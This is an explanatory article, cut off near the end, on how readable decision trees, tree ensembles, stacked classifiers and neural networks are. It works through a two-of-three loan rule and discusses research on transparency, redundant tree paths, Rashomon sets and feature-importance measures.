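# How Readable Are Decision Trees, Tree Ensembles, Stacked Classifiers and Deep Neural Networks?

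## What it means to see how a classifier decides

A classifier is a computer program that assigns an input to one of several classes. Banks use classifiers to approve or refuse loans, hospitals use them to sort scans, and some American judges consult them when setting bail. The input is a list of features, which are measured properties such as a person's income or age. In machine learning, a training procedure, not a person, works out the decision rule from past cases with known outcomes. The resulting model then classifies new cases.

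A classifier can be accurate and still leave a loan officer unable to tell an applicant why the loan was denied. Transparency usually means how well a person can follow, from the model itself, how an input led to an output. Common opinion in the field ranks decision trees near the top for transparency and deep neural networks at the bottom, with combinations of trees or other models somewhere between. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, call such rankings folklore. The label is fair, because a model can be transparent in one of the word's several senses but not in another.

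### Five kinds of classifier

A decision tree is a branching series of questions, each about a single feature. An input starts at the top and takes the branch that matches its features at each question until it reaches a leaf, which holds a class. The questions along the way form the input's path.

A random forest contains many decision trees, often hundreds. Training builds each tree from a different random sample of the past cases and considers only a random subset of the features for each question, so the trees differ. The forest outputs the class that most trees predict, or averages their estimates.

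Boosted models also contain many trees, but training grows them one after another and fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. Each leaf holds a number. To classify an input, the model adds one number per tree to get a score, commonly the log-odds of a class, and compares it with a threshold. Random forests and boosted trees are both called tree ensembles.

In a stacked classifier, several base models, possibly of quite different types, each make a prediction from the features. A meta-learner then takes those predictions as inputs and produces the final output.

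A neural network passes the features through layers of simple arithmetic. Each unit multiplies the values from the layer before by a set of weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the total. A common function, ReLU, replaces negative totals with zero. Units between the inputs and outputs are called hidden units. Training sets the weights, and nobody decides beforehand what a hidden unit should stand for.

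### One loan rule in five forms

Suppose a lender records three yes/no features of each applicant: steady income, low debt and a clean payment record. It approves applicants who have at least two of the three. An applicant with a steady income, low debt and a blemished payment record, written (yes, yes, no), gets the loan. All five constructions can compute this rule.

| Construction | A version that computes the rule | The applicant (yes, yes, no) |
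|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Ask about income, then debt. If the two answers agree, they settle the decision; if they differ, ask about the payment record. | Two answers of yes: approve |
| Random forest | Three trees with one question each, one tree per feature; the majority wins. | Two votes to one: approve |
| Boosted trees | Three trees with one question each, adding +1 for yes and −1 for no; approve if the sum is above zero. | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1: approve |
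| Stack | Base model A approves if income and debt are both good, B if at least one of them is, C if the record is clean. The meta-learner approves when two or more base models do. | A and B approve, C refuses: approve |
| Neural network | With yes as 1 and no as 0, one hidden unit computes max(0, income + debt + record − 1); approve if it is at least 0.5. | max(0, 1) = 1: approve |

Only eight different applicants are possible, and all five models approve the same four. The models therefore differ only in form, meaning the questions, numbers and intermediate values that a person finds when inspecting each one. In practice, different training procedures rarely produce exactly the same function from the same data, so comparisons of real models mix differences in form with differences in accuracy.

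### Three senses of transparency

Lipton (2016) noticed that researchers often called a model interpretable without defining the word. Lipton's paper, *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, gives the standard account of what "transparent" can mean and separates three properties.

A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the whole model and step through every calculation in reasonable time. For a tree, this can mean reading the whole tree or only following the path for one input, and the size of the tree can grow much faster than the length of any one path. A tree with twenty yes-or-no questions on every path has over a million leaves, but checking one applicant takes only twenty answers.

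Decomposability means that each part of the model has its own meaning. For example, a question in a medical tree might pick out all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. The features themselves must make sense, which rules out models with anonymous or heavily engineered inputs. Lipton also warns against trusting such meanings too quickly. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, and the weight on vaccination as a predictor of flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the features also include old age or infancy.

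Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For linear models, one can prove that training converges to a unique solution, but nobody had such a guarantee for deep networks when Lipton wrote. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) makes a similar distinction, using two terms from the philosopher Anders Søgaard. Training opacity means that experts cannot say how the data produced the model's parameters, and inference opacity means that they cannot say why an input led to an output. A refused applicant is asking about inference, so a proof that training converges would not help them.

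Later papers use these terms differently. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses "algorithmic transparency" for an open mathematical process from input to output, which is close to the opposite of Lipton's usage. A survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), nests the three terms, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable. This seems wrong for small neural networks, because a person might work through a network of four hidden units by hand without knowing what any of the units represents.

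Lipton argues that no family of models is inherently transparent. Deep trees, long lists of rules and linear models with thousands of features can all be harder to follow than a compact neural network. The loan rule supports this. The full tree in the table has five questions and six leaves, while the network has one hidden unit. If the rule covered twenty-one features and approved a loan when at least eleven held, the smallest possible tree would have 705,432 leaves, and the network would still need only one hidden unit. Any single path through that tree would be short, though, with at most twenty-one questions.

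### One decision or the whole model

A reader can follow how that enormous tree decides on one applicant, but can't take in the tree as a whole. A local explanation covers a single decision, while a global explanation covers how the model treats all inputs. Here the global explanation is the rule itself. For the applicant (yes, yes, no), a good local explanation is that steady income and low debt were enough for approval, whatever the payment record. Barceló and colleagues call a set of feature values with this property a sufficient reason, and finding the smallest one can be computationally hard. Another local explanation gives the minimum change, which is the smallest number of features that would have to change to flip the decision. For this applicant the number is one, because the lender would refuse them if their income were not steady or their debt were not low.

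A person can get such answers by reading the model or by applying a separate method to it after training. The second approach gives a post hoc explanation. Some post hoc methods, called feature attributions, divide one output among the input features, and Shapley values are the best-known way to do this. Others build a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the original, and report its fidelity, meaning how often the two agree.

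A surrogate can reach the same decision as a model but give only part of the reason. If the lender's model were a black box, someone might offer the surrogate "approve if income is steady". It agrees with the model on six of the eight possible applicants, a fidelity of 75%, and correctly approves the applicant in question. The surrogate "approve if debt is low" also approves the applicant and has the same fidelity. The two give different reasons for the same decision, and each leaves out one of the two facts that settled it.

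### What depth counts

Depth is the number of sequential steps between input and output. A step is a question on a path in a tree, a level of models in a stack, and a layer in a neural network. The example tree is three questions deep on its longest path, the stack has two levels, and the network has two layers, counting the output layer.

Theorists can put all of these classifiers on one scale by fixing a set of elementary operations and counting the longest chain of them. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, explained the usual convention in replies to a blog post, *Boosted Decision Trees for Deep Learning*. A linear classifier has depth 1. A decision tree of any size has depth 2 because it can be written as a sum of products, where each product checks the answers along one path and the sum picks out the leaf that applies. Boosted trees add another sum and have depth 3. One commenter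 objected that the same method would reduce a thousand-layer network to two levels, since its last layer is also a sum. Bengio conceded that the count depends on the chosen operations, but replied that changing them typically only multiplies depth by a constant, and that a layer should count when training adapts it. The convention was meant for comparing what models can represent, and it does not measure reading effort, because it gives a tree of three questions the same depth as a tree of three hundred.

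The kind of input each step receives probably matters more to a reader. Each new question in a tree concerns an original feature, so a person can always restate the path so far as a list of plain conditions. The second level of a stack receives predictions, which have a name (the estimated chance of repayment, say) but are computed by another model. Later layers of a network receive the outputs of hidden units, which have no names. *Deep Forest* (2017) uses the same difference in a conjecture about why deep networks are accurate: trees and boosting also proceed step by step, but they always work on the original features and never create new ones. The difference also suggests that ten more questions on a path and ten more layers in a network need not reduce transparency by the same amount. A model can also grow in size without getting deeper, as in a forest of five hundred trees with one question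 each.

### The dispute over explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018) makes the best-known argument that people should insist on readable models when a decision could deny someone a loan or their liberty. The article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019. Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or if its owner keeps it secret. Rudin argues that an explanation that matched a black box on every case could replace it, so a separate explanation must be wrong on some cases. If it agrees with the model on 90% of cases, it is wrong on the other 10%, and a person given one explanation cannot tell whether theirs is wrong.

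Rudin also argues that matching a model's outputs does not show how the model decides, because an explanation can give the same answers using different features. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict re-arrest. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin argues that race correlates with age and criminal history, so the fitted model could use race even if COMPAS never did.

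The argument assumes that every explanation stands in for the whole model, but some post hoc explanations describe only part of its behavior. For example, "Steady income and low debt guarantee approval" is exactly true of all five loan models, though it does not reproduce any of them. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) repeats the broad version of the argument, that post hoc explanations only approximate a model's outputs and have no formal connection to the model. This is true of surrogates but not of sufficient reasons, which are provable facts about the model.

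Rudin also claims that readable models usually lose little or no accuracy when the features are meaningful. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. She proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) limits the accuracy claim to noisy problems, where people with identical features can have different outcomes. Many models then do about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple. She grants that complex networks dominate in vision and language. Lending is one of the noisy problems, and she cites Bruce Hoadley of the credit-scoring firm Fair Isaac, who found that an additive scorecard slightly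 outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. That is one practitioner's report from 2001, though Rudin points to newer credit data with a similar result.

Defenders of post hoc explanation mostly concede that it is approximate but argue that it is still useful. Hatherley and colleagues observe that human experts also give reasons that do not match how they reached their judgements, but doctors rely on those reasons anyway. They cite an experiment in which radiologists working with an AI system identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when they had maps of the image regions that influenced the system. They also report studies with contrary findings, including one in which explanations worsened the joint performance of people and AI. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, makes a similar argument for science, which has always learned from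 simplified models, but acknowledges a proof that popular attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring a network's behaviour.

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) compared explained black boxes with a readable model on 13 real datasets. They trained four kinds of black box, including random forests, boosted trees and neural networks, and turned each explanation into a predictor by adding up the effects it assigns to the features. They measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The black boxes averaged 0.917, a readable additive model trained directly on the data averaged 0.900, and the predictor rebuilt from Shapley-based explanations averaged 0.895. Selbæk and Hammer take this as leaning against Rudin, since the black box is more accurate and its explanation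 conveys nearly as much as the readable model does, though they add that a fidelity score cannot settle questions such as whether a person can contest a decision. But they also attribute the black box's remaining advantage to interactions between features, which no additive explanation can convey, so the explanation leaves out the source of the extra accuracy that justifies using the black box.

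## A single decision tree: reading the path

Training a decision tree means using past cases to choose its questions one at a time. The usual procedure, which the programs CART and C4.5 follow, starts with all the cases in one group, tries every yes-or-no question and keeps the one that separates the classes best. It then does the same with each of the two smaller groups, and stops dividing a group when it contains only one class or too few cases. The procedure is greedy: it takes the best question at each point and never revises an earlier choice.

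CART compares questions using Gini impurity, a measure of how mixed a group is. With two classes, a group in which a share *p* was approved has impurity 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is zero if everyone in the group had the same outcome and 0.5 if the group divides evenly. A question's score is the average impurity of the two groups it creates, weighted by their sizes, and CART picks the question with the lowest score. C4.5 works the same way but uses entropy, −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*), instead of Gini impurity.

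In this example, the tree is built from 80 past loan cases, ten for each of the eight possible applicants, with decisions that follow the two-out-of-three rule. Half got the loan, so the impurity at the start is 0.5. A question about income splits the cases into 40 applicants with a steady income, 30 of whom got the loan, and 40 without, 10 of whom did. Each group has an impurity of 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.375. Questions about debt and payment record give the same result, and here the procedure breaks the tie in favour of income. Among the applicants with a steady income, a question about debt then separates 20 with low debt, all approved, from 20 with high debt, half of them approved. That lowers the average impurity in this branch to 0.25, and a question about the payment record lowers it to zero. The branch without steady income develops in the same way.

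The finished tree has five questions and six leaves, and therefore six paths:

| Path | Decision | Conditions that are enough by themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Steady income, low debt | Approve | Both |
| Steady income, high debt, clean record | Approve | Income and record |
| Steady income, high debt, blemished record | Refuse | Debt and record |
| No steady income, low debt, clean record | Approve | Debt and record |
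| No steady income, low debt, blemished record | Refuse | Income and record |
| No steady income, high debt | Refuse | Both |

The applicant (yes, yes, no) has a steady income, low debt and a blemished payment record. The tree decides after two questions, without using the payment record, so the answers about income and debt fully explain the decision. A reader can also find the smallest change that would lead to a refusal by counting, for each path that ends in "refuse", how many of its answers differ from the applicant's. Here the lowest count is one.

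### Paths longer than the reason

An applicant with a steady income, high debt and a clean record (yes, no, yes) follows a path with three questions, but a steady income and a clean record are enough for approval whatever the debt. High debt is one of the conditions on the path, but it would be absurd to give it as a reason for granting the loan.

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, call such a path redundant. Four of the six paths above are redundant. Reordering the questions would not remove the redundancy, because in any order some applicants' first two answers differ. Those applicants need a third question, and the two of their three answers that agree are enough to determine the result.

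A path can be arbitrarily longer than the reason for its decision. Izza and colleagues consider a rule that approves anyone who meets at least one of *m* conditions. Any tree that computes this rule exactly has a path with *m* questions on which the last answer alone is enough to justify approval. They also prove that a tree has no redundant paths only if every path is a sufficient reason from which nothing can be dropped, and argue that few functions allow such a tree.

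Redundant paths are common in practice. Izza and colleagues trained trees on 67 public datasets with two programs, ITI and Interpretable AI, the second of which aims to produce readable trees. On average, 46.9% of the paths in ITI's trees were redundant, as were 32.1% of those in Interpretable AI's. In Interpretable AI's tree for a lending dataset, 73% of the 23 paths were redundant. They also examined 24 example trees from textbooks and research papers, all of which had at least one redundant path. Even a tree with two questions can have one. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) gives an example based on a textbook drawing of crosses and circles, where one of the three paths is redundant. The number of unnecessary questions on a path is much larger in deep trees. One path in a tree for thyroid data had a length of 40, although five or six features were enough to determine the decision.

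Removing the excess is easy, though. Conditions are dropped from the path one at a time, and a condition can go if every path to a different decision still conflicts with at least one of those that remain. For (yes, no, yes), dropping the debt condition leaves steady income and a clean record, which is enough because each of the three paths to refusal includes either no steady income or a blemished record. Dropping income as well would let in the path "no steady income, high debt", so income has to stay. Removing the excess took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree for the Interpretable AI trees and 0.29 seconds for the ITI trees. This speed is special to single trees. *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) found that nine standard kinds of question about a classifier are all tractable for trees, but none of them are for forests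 or neural networks.

A path with redundant conditions is still a sufficient reason for the prediction, and a short program can remove those conditions exactly. So Izza and colleagues seem to go too far when they conclude that trees should not be called interpretable, if the word means that explanations are succinct. Their finding is still a good reason not to treat each path in a printed tree as the explanation.

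### Size and instability

Each extra level of questions can double the number of leaves, and greedy growth can produce trees arbitrarily larger than the smallest one that would work. One tree that Izza and colleagues trained had 9,969 nodes and a depth of 60, which is too large to read as a whole.

A small change in the data can also change a tree a great deal. In the 80 loan cases, the three possible first questions tied. If we add one approved applicant with low debt and a clean record but no steady income, the question about income leaves an average impurity of 0.384, against 0.372 for debt or payment record, so income can no longer be the first question.

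Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023), in *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, show the same thing with hospital data. They trained a tree on half of their training data about sarcoma patients, then retrained it on all of it, as if more patients had arrived. The first tree was four questions deep and used five features, while the second was two questions deep and used two features. They attribute this to many different trees predicting about equally well, so that a slight change in the data can switch the procedure from one tree to another. Their remedy is to train many trees on resampled data and prefer one that resembles the others. In the sarcoma example, the tree chosen this way kept the same features after retraining, and one threshold moved slightly. Over six medical datasets, the most stable trees were 38% more stable than the most accurate ones, but their AUC was 0.04 lower.

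Even when a tree's questions stay the same, a leaf's answer can change, because the leaf may hold only a few past cases. *Decomposing Observational Multiplicity in Decision Trees* (2026) separates this noise within leaves from instability in the tree's structure, and proves that the structural part vanishes as the data grow, provided that the structure stabilizes.

Correlated features are a common source of near-ties. Suppose the lender also records whether an applicant has a permanent job, and this agrees with steady income for almost everyone. If the tree asks about income first, the job question separates almost nothing further and may never appear. In a slightly different sample, the job question comes first and income is left out. A reader of either tree would think one feature was decisive and the other irrelevant.

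### Searching for the best small tree

Greedy growth can miss a good tree because some questions pay off only in combination. Return to the 40 applicants with a steady income. If the tree approved all of them, it would be wrong about 10. A question about debt does not reduce that number, because half of the 20 with high debt still got the loan. A procedure that kept a question only if it removed errors at once would stop here, although two questions, debt and then payment record, would remove all 10 errors. (This is one reason for using impurity, which did fall.)

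An optimal sparse tree is the best tree overall under a price for size. The search minimises

errors + γ × number of leaves

over all trees up to some maximum depth, where γ is the number of errors that one more leaf must save to be worth having. With γ = 2, the six-leaf loan tree costs 0 + 12 = 12, and the tree with only the income question costs 20 + 4 = 24. If γ is above 5, the single question wins. The choice of γ is therefore a decision about how much accuracy to give up for a tree that people can read.

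Finding the best tree is NP-hard. With 20 yes/no features, there are about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ possible trees of depth four. Current programs avoid checking most of them by solving the problem for each subgroup of cases once, storing the result, and discarding a question as soon as they can prove that no tree beginning with it will beat the best found so far. They often finish in seconds for trees of limited size. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which the best trees were one to two percentage points more accurate than greedy trees on average, and up to ten points more accurate on some datasets.

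Babbar and colleagues also found that greedy questions do most harm near the top of the tree and are almost as good as optimal ones close to the leaves. Their algorithm, SPLIT, searches thoroughly for the first few levels and fills in the rest greedily, which makes it over 100 times faster than fully optimal methods with negligible loss. A newer paper, *Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction* (Tu and Fan, 2026), shrinks the data instead. Its method restricts the search to a limited set of features, then merges cases that become identical and gives each merged case a weight. It ran up to 121 times faster than STreeD, a leading exact program. The resulting tree is provably the best for the chosen features, but the method doesn't guarantee that those are the right features.

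### Many trees, nearly equal

Finding the best tree does not remove the near-ties. For the loan data, twelve different trees have six leaves and no errors, because any of the three features can come first and either of the other two can come next on each side. All twelve make the same decisions, but they can give different paths for the same applicant. For (yes, yes, no), four of the trees reach approval through income and debt alone, while the other eight also include the blemished payment record. The sufficient reason, steady income and low debt, is the same in all twelve because it depends on the decisions, not on the order of the questions.

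The statistician Leo Breiman called the existence of many equally good models the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which four witnesses give contradictory accounts of a murder. The Rashomon set of trees contains every tree up to a given depth whose loss is within a tolerance, say 3%, of the lowest possible. With real data, the trees in the set disagree about some cases, so one tree may approve an applicant and another that is practically as good may refuse them.

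Listing the whole set is harder than finding one best tree. With ten features and depth four it can contain more than 10¹² trees. TreeFARMS (2022) was the first program to do it for sparse trees. Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025), in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, produce the trees in order of quality, so a user can stop after the best thousand, and run up to two orders of magnitude faster. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, give up the guarantee of completeness. For each possible question, PRAXIS makes a quick estimate of how good a tree could follow it, and skips the question if the estimate exceeds the tolerance. Where the exact set was available for comparison, PRAXIS found on average at least 98% of it on every dataset. These are the run times for trees up to five questions deep within 3% of the best:

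| Dataset | Cases | Yes/no features | PRAXIS | SORTeD | TreeFARMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 4,966 | 44 | 0.1 seconds | 7 seconds | 65 seconds |
| Credit | 30,000 | 225 | 26 seconds | 18 hours | Did not finish |
| Churn | 5,000 | 472 | 35 seconds | 34 hours | Did not finish |
| Higgs | 11,000,000 | 84 | 40 minutes | Did not finish | Did not finish |

"Did not finish" means the program needed more than 90 hours or 200 GB of memory. In these runs, each extra leaf had to prevent errors on 2% of the cases, a fairly strict requirement that keeps the trees small.

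All three programs require yes/no features, so someone must first divide numbers such as income into a few ranges. *ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that works with every possible cut-off. On a bike-rental dataset, its exact version took 23 minutes, while SORTeD took 24 hours. On a larger census dataset, the exact version took 39 hours and an approximate version took about five minutes. As the program added finer cut-offs, it found more trees, more features that good trees use, and more cases on which good trees disagree.

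### From the tree to the world

A small tree that predicts new cases well shows that a short rule can predict the outcome about that well, but not that the features in the tree cause the outcome or that the features left out are irrelevant. Bertsimas and Digalakis go further, arguing that a tree cannot teach anything trustworthy about the underlying problem if it changes greatly when the data change slightly.

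A Rashomon set, the set of all near-optimal trees, is a better basis for claims about which variables matter than any single tree. If every tree in the set uses payment history, then no tree of that size does as well without it on these data. If half of the trees use income and the other half use permanent employment, a reader has no basis in these data for preferring one variable over the other.

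Even a feature that appears in every good tree may be a proxy for something nobody recorded. Suppose careful people tend to find steady work and repay their loans, but the lender has no measure of carefulness. Trees trained on different samples will then keep splitting on income first. An applicant who sees the tree and finds steady work as a result will get the loan, but may be no more likely to repay it.

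## Random forests and boosted trees: when trees vote or add up

A random forest makes use of the instability of single trees. It combines the answers of many different trees, so the quirks of any one tree have less effect on the result.

For each tree, the training procedure draws cases at random from the original set, with replacement, until the sample is as large as that set. Some cases appear more than once, and about 37% do not appear at all. At each question, the procedure picks a few features at random, often about the square root of the total number, and looks for the best question about only those features. *Interpreting random forest classification models using a feature contribution method* (Palczewska, Palczewski and colleagues, 2013) describes the standard recipe, in which each tree grows as far as it can and a random draw settles tied votes.

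More trees make the result steadier. Porvatov, Dukhovny and Lange (2026), in *How Many Trees in a Random Forest?*, explain that the variance due to the random draws shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of trees, so four times as many trees halve the typical fluctuation. The cases a tree did not train on are its out-of-bag cases. They let us test the forest without setting aside data, because we can predict each past case using only the trees that did not train on it.

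### A rule that no tree contains

If each tree classifies the 80 past loan cases with a single test, it uses one feature picked at random, because there are three features and the square root of three rounds down to one. A tree that tests income approves everyone with a steady income and is right about 60 of the 80 cases. A tree that tests only debt or only payment record also gets 60 right. A forest with one tree of each kind gets all 80 right.

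None of these trees contains the rule "two of three", which comes only from counting their votes. Each tree tests one feature and is wrong about a quarter of the cases. A forest of 300 such trees still follows the rule as long as each feature appears in fewer than half of them. If 151 trees test income, income alone determines the forest's output. Each tree looks the same in either forest, so a reader has to count how many trees test each feature to find out which rule applies.

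These trees are artificially small. Fully grown, each would learn the whole rule from such clean data. In forests for real problems, each tree usually captures part of the pattern along with chance patterns in its own sample, and an applicant follows five hundred paths instead of one. Each path is still a readable list of conditions. Together, the conditions on the paths of all the trees that voted to approve guarantee approval, but the combined list may mention most of what the lender knows about the applicant. Shortening the list is hard because it requires considering every way in which hundreds of votes could combine. Most users settle for scores that measure how much each feature mattered.

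### Dividing one prediction among the features

Every group of cases in a tree has a share that was approved. An applicant's path begins at the base rate, which is the share among all cases, and each question moves the applicant to a group with a different share. Palczewska and colleagues credit each of these changes to the feature in the question, so that

prediction = base rate + sum of the changes along the path.

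In the six-leaf loan tree, the base rate is 0.5. For the applicant (yes, yes, no), the share rises to 0.75 after the income question and to 1.0 after the debt question, so income and debt get +0.25 each. Payment record gets 0 because the path ends before any question about it.

These numbers depend on the order of the questions. The trees below make the same decision about every possible applicant, but they divide the credit for this one differently:

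| Order of questions on the path | Income | Debt | Payment record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt | +0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
| Record, income, debt | +0.25 | +0.50 | −0.25 |
| Record, debt, income | +0.50 | +0.25 | −0.25 |

When the path needs a third question, that question gets 0.50, because the group reaching it is evenly divided and the answer decides the class. Shapley values, which TreeSHAP computes for tree ensembles, are meant to remove this dependence on the order of the questions by averaging over every order.

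For a forest, the method averages the contributions over the trees. In the forest of three one-question trees, income and debt contribute about +0.083 each and payment record contributes −0.083, which brings the prediction to 0.583. So the blemished record contributed nothing in the single tree but lowers the applicant's prediction in the forest, although both models approve the same applicants.

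The sum of 0.583 also differs from the vote share of two thirds. Palczewska and colleagues show that contributions add up to the vote share if every leaf holds cases of a single class. Fully grown trees usually meet this condition, but depth-limited trees often do not.

Path contributions can still show a user how each feature affected a prediction, which a vote count does not. In Palczewska and colleagues' example, two trees classify ten irises as *versicolor* or *virginica*. For one flower, petal length contributes −0.625 to the probability of *virginica* and sepal width +0.125, which takes the base rate of 0.5 down to zero. For another, the same two features contribute −0.125 and +0.125, so the forest stays undecided at 0.5 because the evidence cancels out, not because there is none. *Unpack Local Model Interpretation for GBDT* (2020) extends the method to boosted trees.

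### Ranking the features of a whole forest

Impurity importance measures how much a feature helped to sort the training cases, over all the trees. In a single tree, the importance of a feature is the sum, over every question about it, of

(cases that reach the question ÷ all cases) × fall in impurity.

The forest's figure is the average over its trees. In the six-leaf loan tree, the income question applies to all 80 cases and lowers the impurity from 0.5 to 0.375, so income scores 0.125. Each of the two debt questions applies to half the cases and also lowers the impurity by 0.125, so debt scores 0.125 in total. Each of the two payment record questions applies to a quarter of the cases but lowers the impurity from 0.5 to zero, so payment record scores 0.25. By this measure, payment record is twice as important as income or debt, although all three count equally in the rule.

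These differences average out in a forest whose trees split on features in different orders, but a bias toward features with many values remains. A yes/no feature offers one way to divide a group, while income in dollars offers almost as many as there are people in the group. Some of these cut-offs will separate approved from refused cases by luck. Training picks the luckiest, and the gain adds to the feature's measured importance. A split never raises the average impurity, so lucky gains accumulate instead of cancelling.

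Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, proved a limit on this bias. Under mild assumptions, the expected total importance of irrelevant features is at most proportional to *d* log(*np*)/*m*, where *d* is the tree's maximum depth, *n* the number of cases, *p* the number of features and *m* the minimum leaf size. The limit is loosest for deep trees with tiny leaves, which forests usually have.

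Li and colleagues also found a correction. They showed that a feature's impurity importance in a tree is proportional to the average, over the training cases, of its path contribution multiplied by the outcome (1 for approved, 0 for refused). The bias arises because the importance is computed on the same cases used to build the tree, so they compute this average on the out-of-bag cases instead. A lucky split is unrelated to the outcomes of those cases, so its contributions there should average out to about zero. Measuring the fall in impurity on the out-of-bag cases would not be enough, because that fall still cannot be negative.

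They tested the correction on simulated data with 50 features, only five of which affected the outcome. Those five had few distinct values, which makes the task as hard as possible for impurity importance. They scored each measure by its AUC, which here is the chance that it ranks a relevant feature above an irrelevant one. For classification with fully grown trees, ordinary impurity importance scored 0.12, far worse than guessing, and the out-of-bag version scored 0.76. When every leaf had to hold at least 100 cases, the ordinary version improved to 0.63.

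Permutation importance measures how far a model's accuracy falls when a feature's values are shuffled among the cases, without using the trees' internal structure. In the loan data, shuffling payment record gives half of the cases a different value, and this changes the prediction only for the half of those cases whose answers about income and debt differ. Accuracy therefore drops from 100% to 75%. Shuffling income or debt causes the same drop, so this measure does treat the three features alike.

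Shuffling can be badly misleading, however, when features are correlated. Suppose the lender again records whether applicants have permanent jobs, and this time the answer always matches whether they have steady income. A forest has six one-question trees, one about income, one about the job, two about debt and two about payment record, and it still follows the two-out-of-three rule. Shuffling debt lowers accuracy by 25 points. Shuffling income lowers it by only 12.5, because the job tree's vote doesn't change. If the income and job trees disagree, the worst result is a tie, which the random draw settles correctly half the time.

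Suppose we add a third duplicate, such as a monthly salary payment, and give debt and payment record three trees each. Shuffling any one duplicate does not reduce accuracy, because the trees that use the other two outvote the tree that uses it. All three duplicates look useless, yet the forest relies on steady employment as much as on debt. Shuffling also tests the model on impossible applicants, such as one with a permanent job and no steady income.

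Near-duplicate features are a problem for impurity importance too, because chance decides which of them a question uses and so which gets the credit. Porvatov and colleagues point out that importances therefore generally need far more trees to stabilize than predictions do. Leo Breiman, who introduced random forests, and Adele Cutler wrote that they sometimes ran 5,000 trees to get stable importances.

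Neither ranking shows whether a feature helps or hurts an applicant, or how features combine. He, Lyu and Jiang (2023) report in *Interpreting Deep Forest through Feature Contribution and MDI Feature Importance* that both measures reflect interactions between features but cannot separate them from each feature's individual effect.

### Boosting: trees that correct a running total

In gradient boosting, the usual form of boosted trees, the total starts as a constant. If the aim is to reduce squared error, each new tree learns to predict the true outcome minus the current total, up to a constant factor. The model then adds a fraction of the new tree's output, called the learning rate, and repeats, often hundreds of times:

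score = starting value + learning rate × (tree 1 + tree 2 + … + tree *T*).

For the loan data, let the outcome be 1 for approved and 0 for refused, let each tree ask one question, and set the learning rate to 1. The total starts at 0.5. The average error is then +0.25 among applicants with a steady income and −0.25 among the others, so the first tree adds those two numbers. The second tree does the same for debt and the third for payment record. The score becomes

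0.5 + 0.5 × (number of yes answers − 1.5),

and the model approves when the score is above 0.5. In other words, it counts the yes answers, subtracts 1.5 and checks whether the result is positive. For (yes, yes, no) the result is 0.5, and the applicant gets the loan. A fourth one-question tree would find nothing to correct, because the remaining errors average zero on both sides of every question.

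Each tree in a random forest is a classifier by itself. The two-hundredth tree of a boosted model corrects the sum of the 199 before it and means little alone, so a reader has to look at the sum of all the trees.

### One curve per feature

The total is easy to read when each tree asks only one question. A one-question tree about income adds one number below some cut-off and another above it, so all the trees about income add up to a single staircase-shaped curve that gives the points for each income. A model with 500 one-question trees and ten features can therefore be written exactly as ten curves. To score an applicant, one looks up a number on each curve and adds the ten numbers to the starting value. Statisticians call this form a generalized additive model.

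The forest of three one-question trees also reduces to a sum with one term per feature. So how easy the whole model is to read depends mostly on how many features each tree combines, and little on how many trees there are or whether they vote or add.

Two features interact if the effect of one on the score depends on the value of the other. Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel (2020) observe in *Feature Interactions in XGBoost* that features which never occur in the same tree cannot interact. A path with *d* questions involves at most *d* features, so trees of depth *d* allow interactions among at most *d* features. *Random Planted Forest* (2020) suggests that this limit is part of the reason boosting succeeds.

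Yang, Sudjianto and colleagues (2024), in *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning*, use this fact to rewrite a boosted model in readable form. They group the leaves of all the trees by the features on their paths. Leaves that involve only income add up to the income curve, leaves that involve income and debt add up to a table for that pair, and so on. A second step, purification, takes any part of a table that one feature can account for by itself and moves it into that feature's curve. Otherwise some of the effect of income could end up in the table for income and debt, and the same model could be described in many different ways. A reader can view the curves as line plots and the pair tables as heat maps. In practice, the method stops at three features per table because larger tables become unmanageable.

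They ran XGBoost, a widely used boosting program, with different limits on depth. The credit task was to predict defaults among 30,000 Taiwanese card holders, and the other was to predict hourly bike rentals. A higher AUC is better, and a lower error is better:

| Greatest depth | Credit: AUC | Credit: parts to read | Bike rentals: error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.772 | 18 curves | 0.662 |
| 2 | 0.774 | 18 curves, 93 pairs | 0.413 |
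| 3 | 0.776 | 18 curves, 160 pairs, 265 triples | 0.401 |
| 5 | 0.775 | Too complex to split up | 0.395 |

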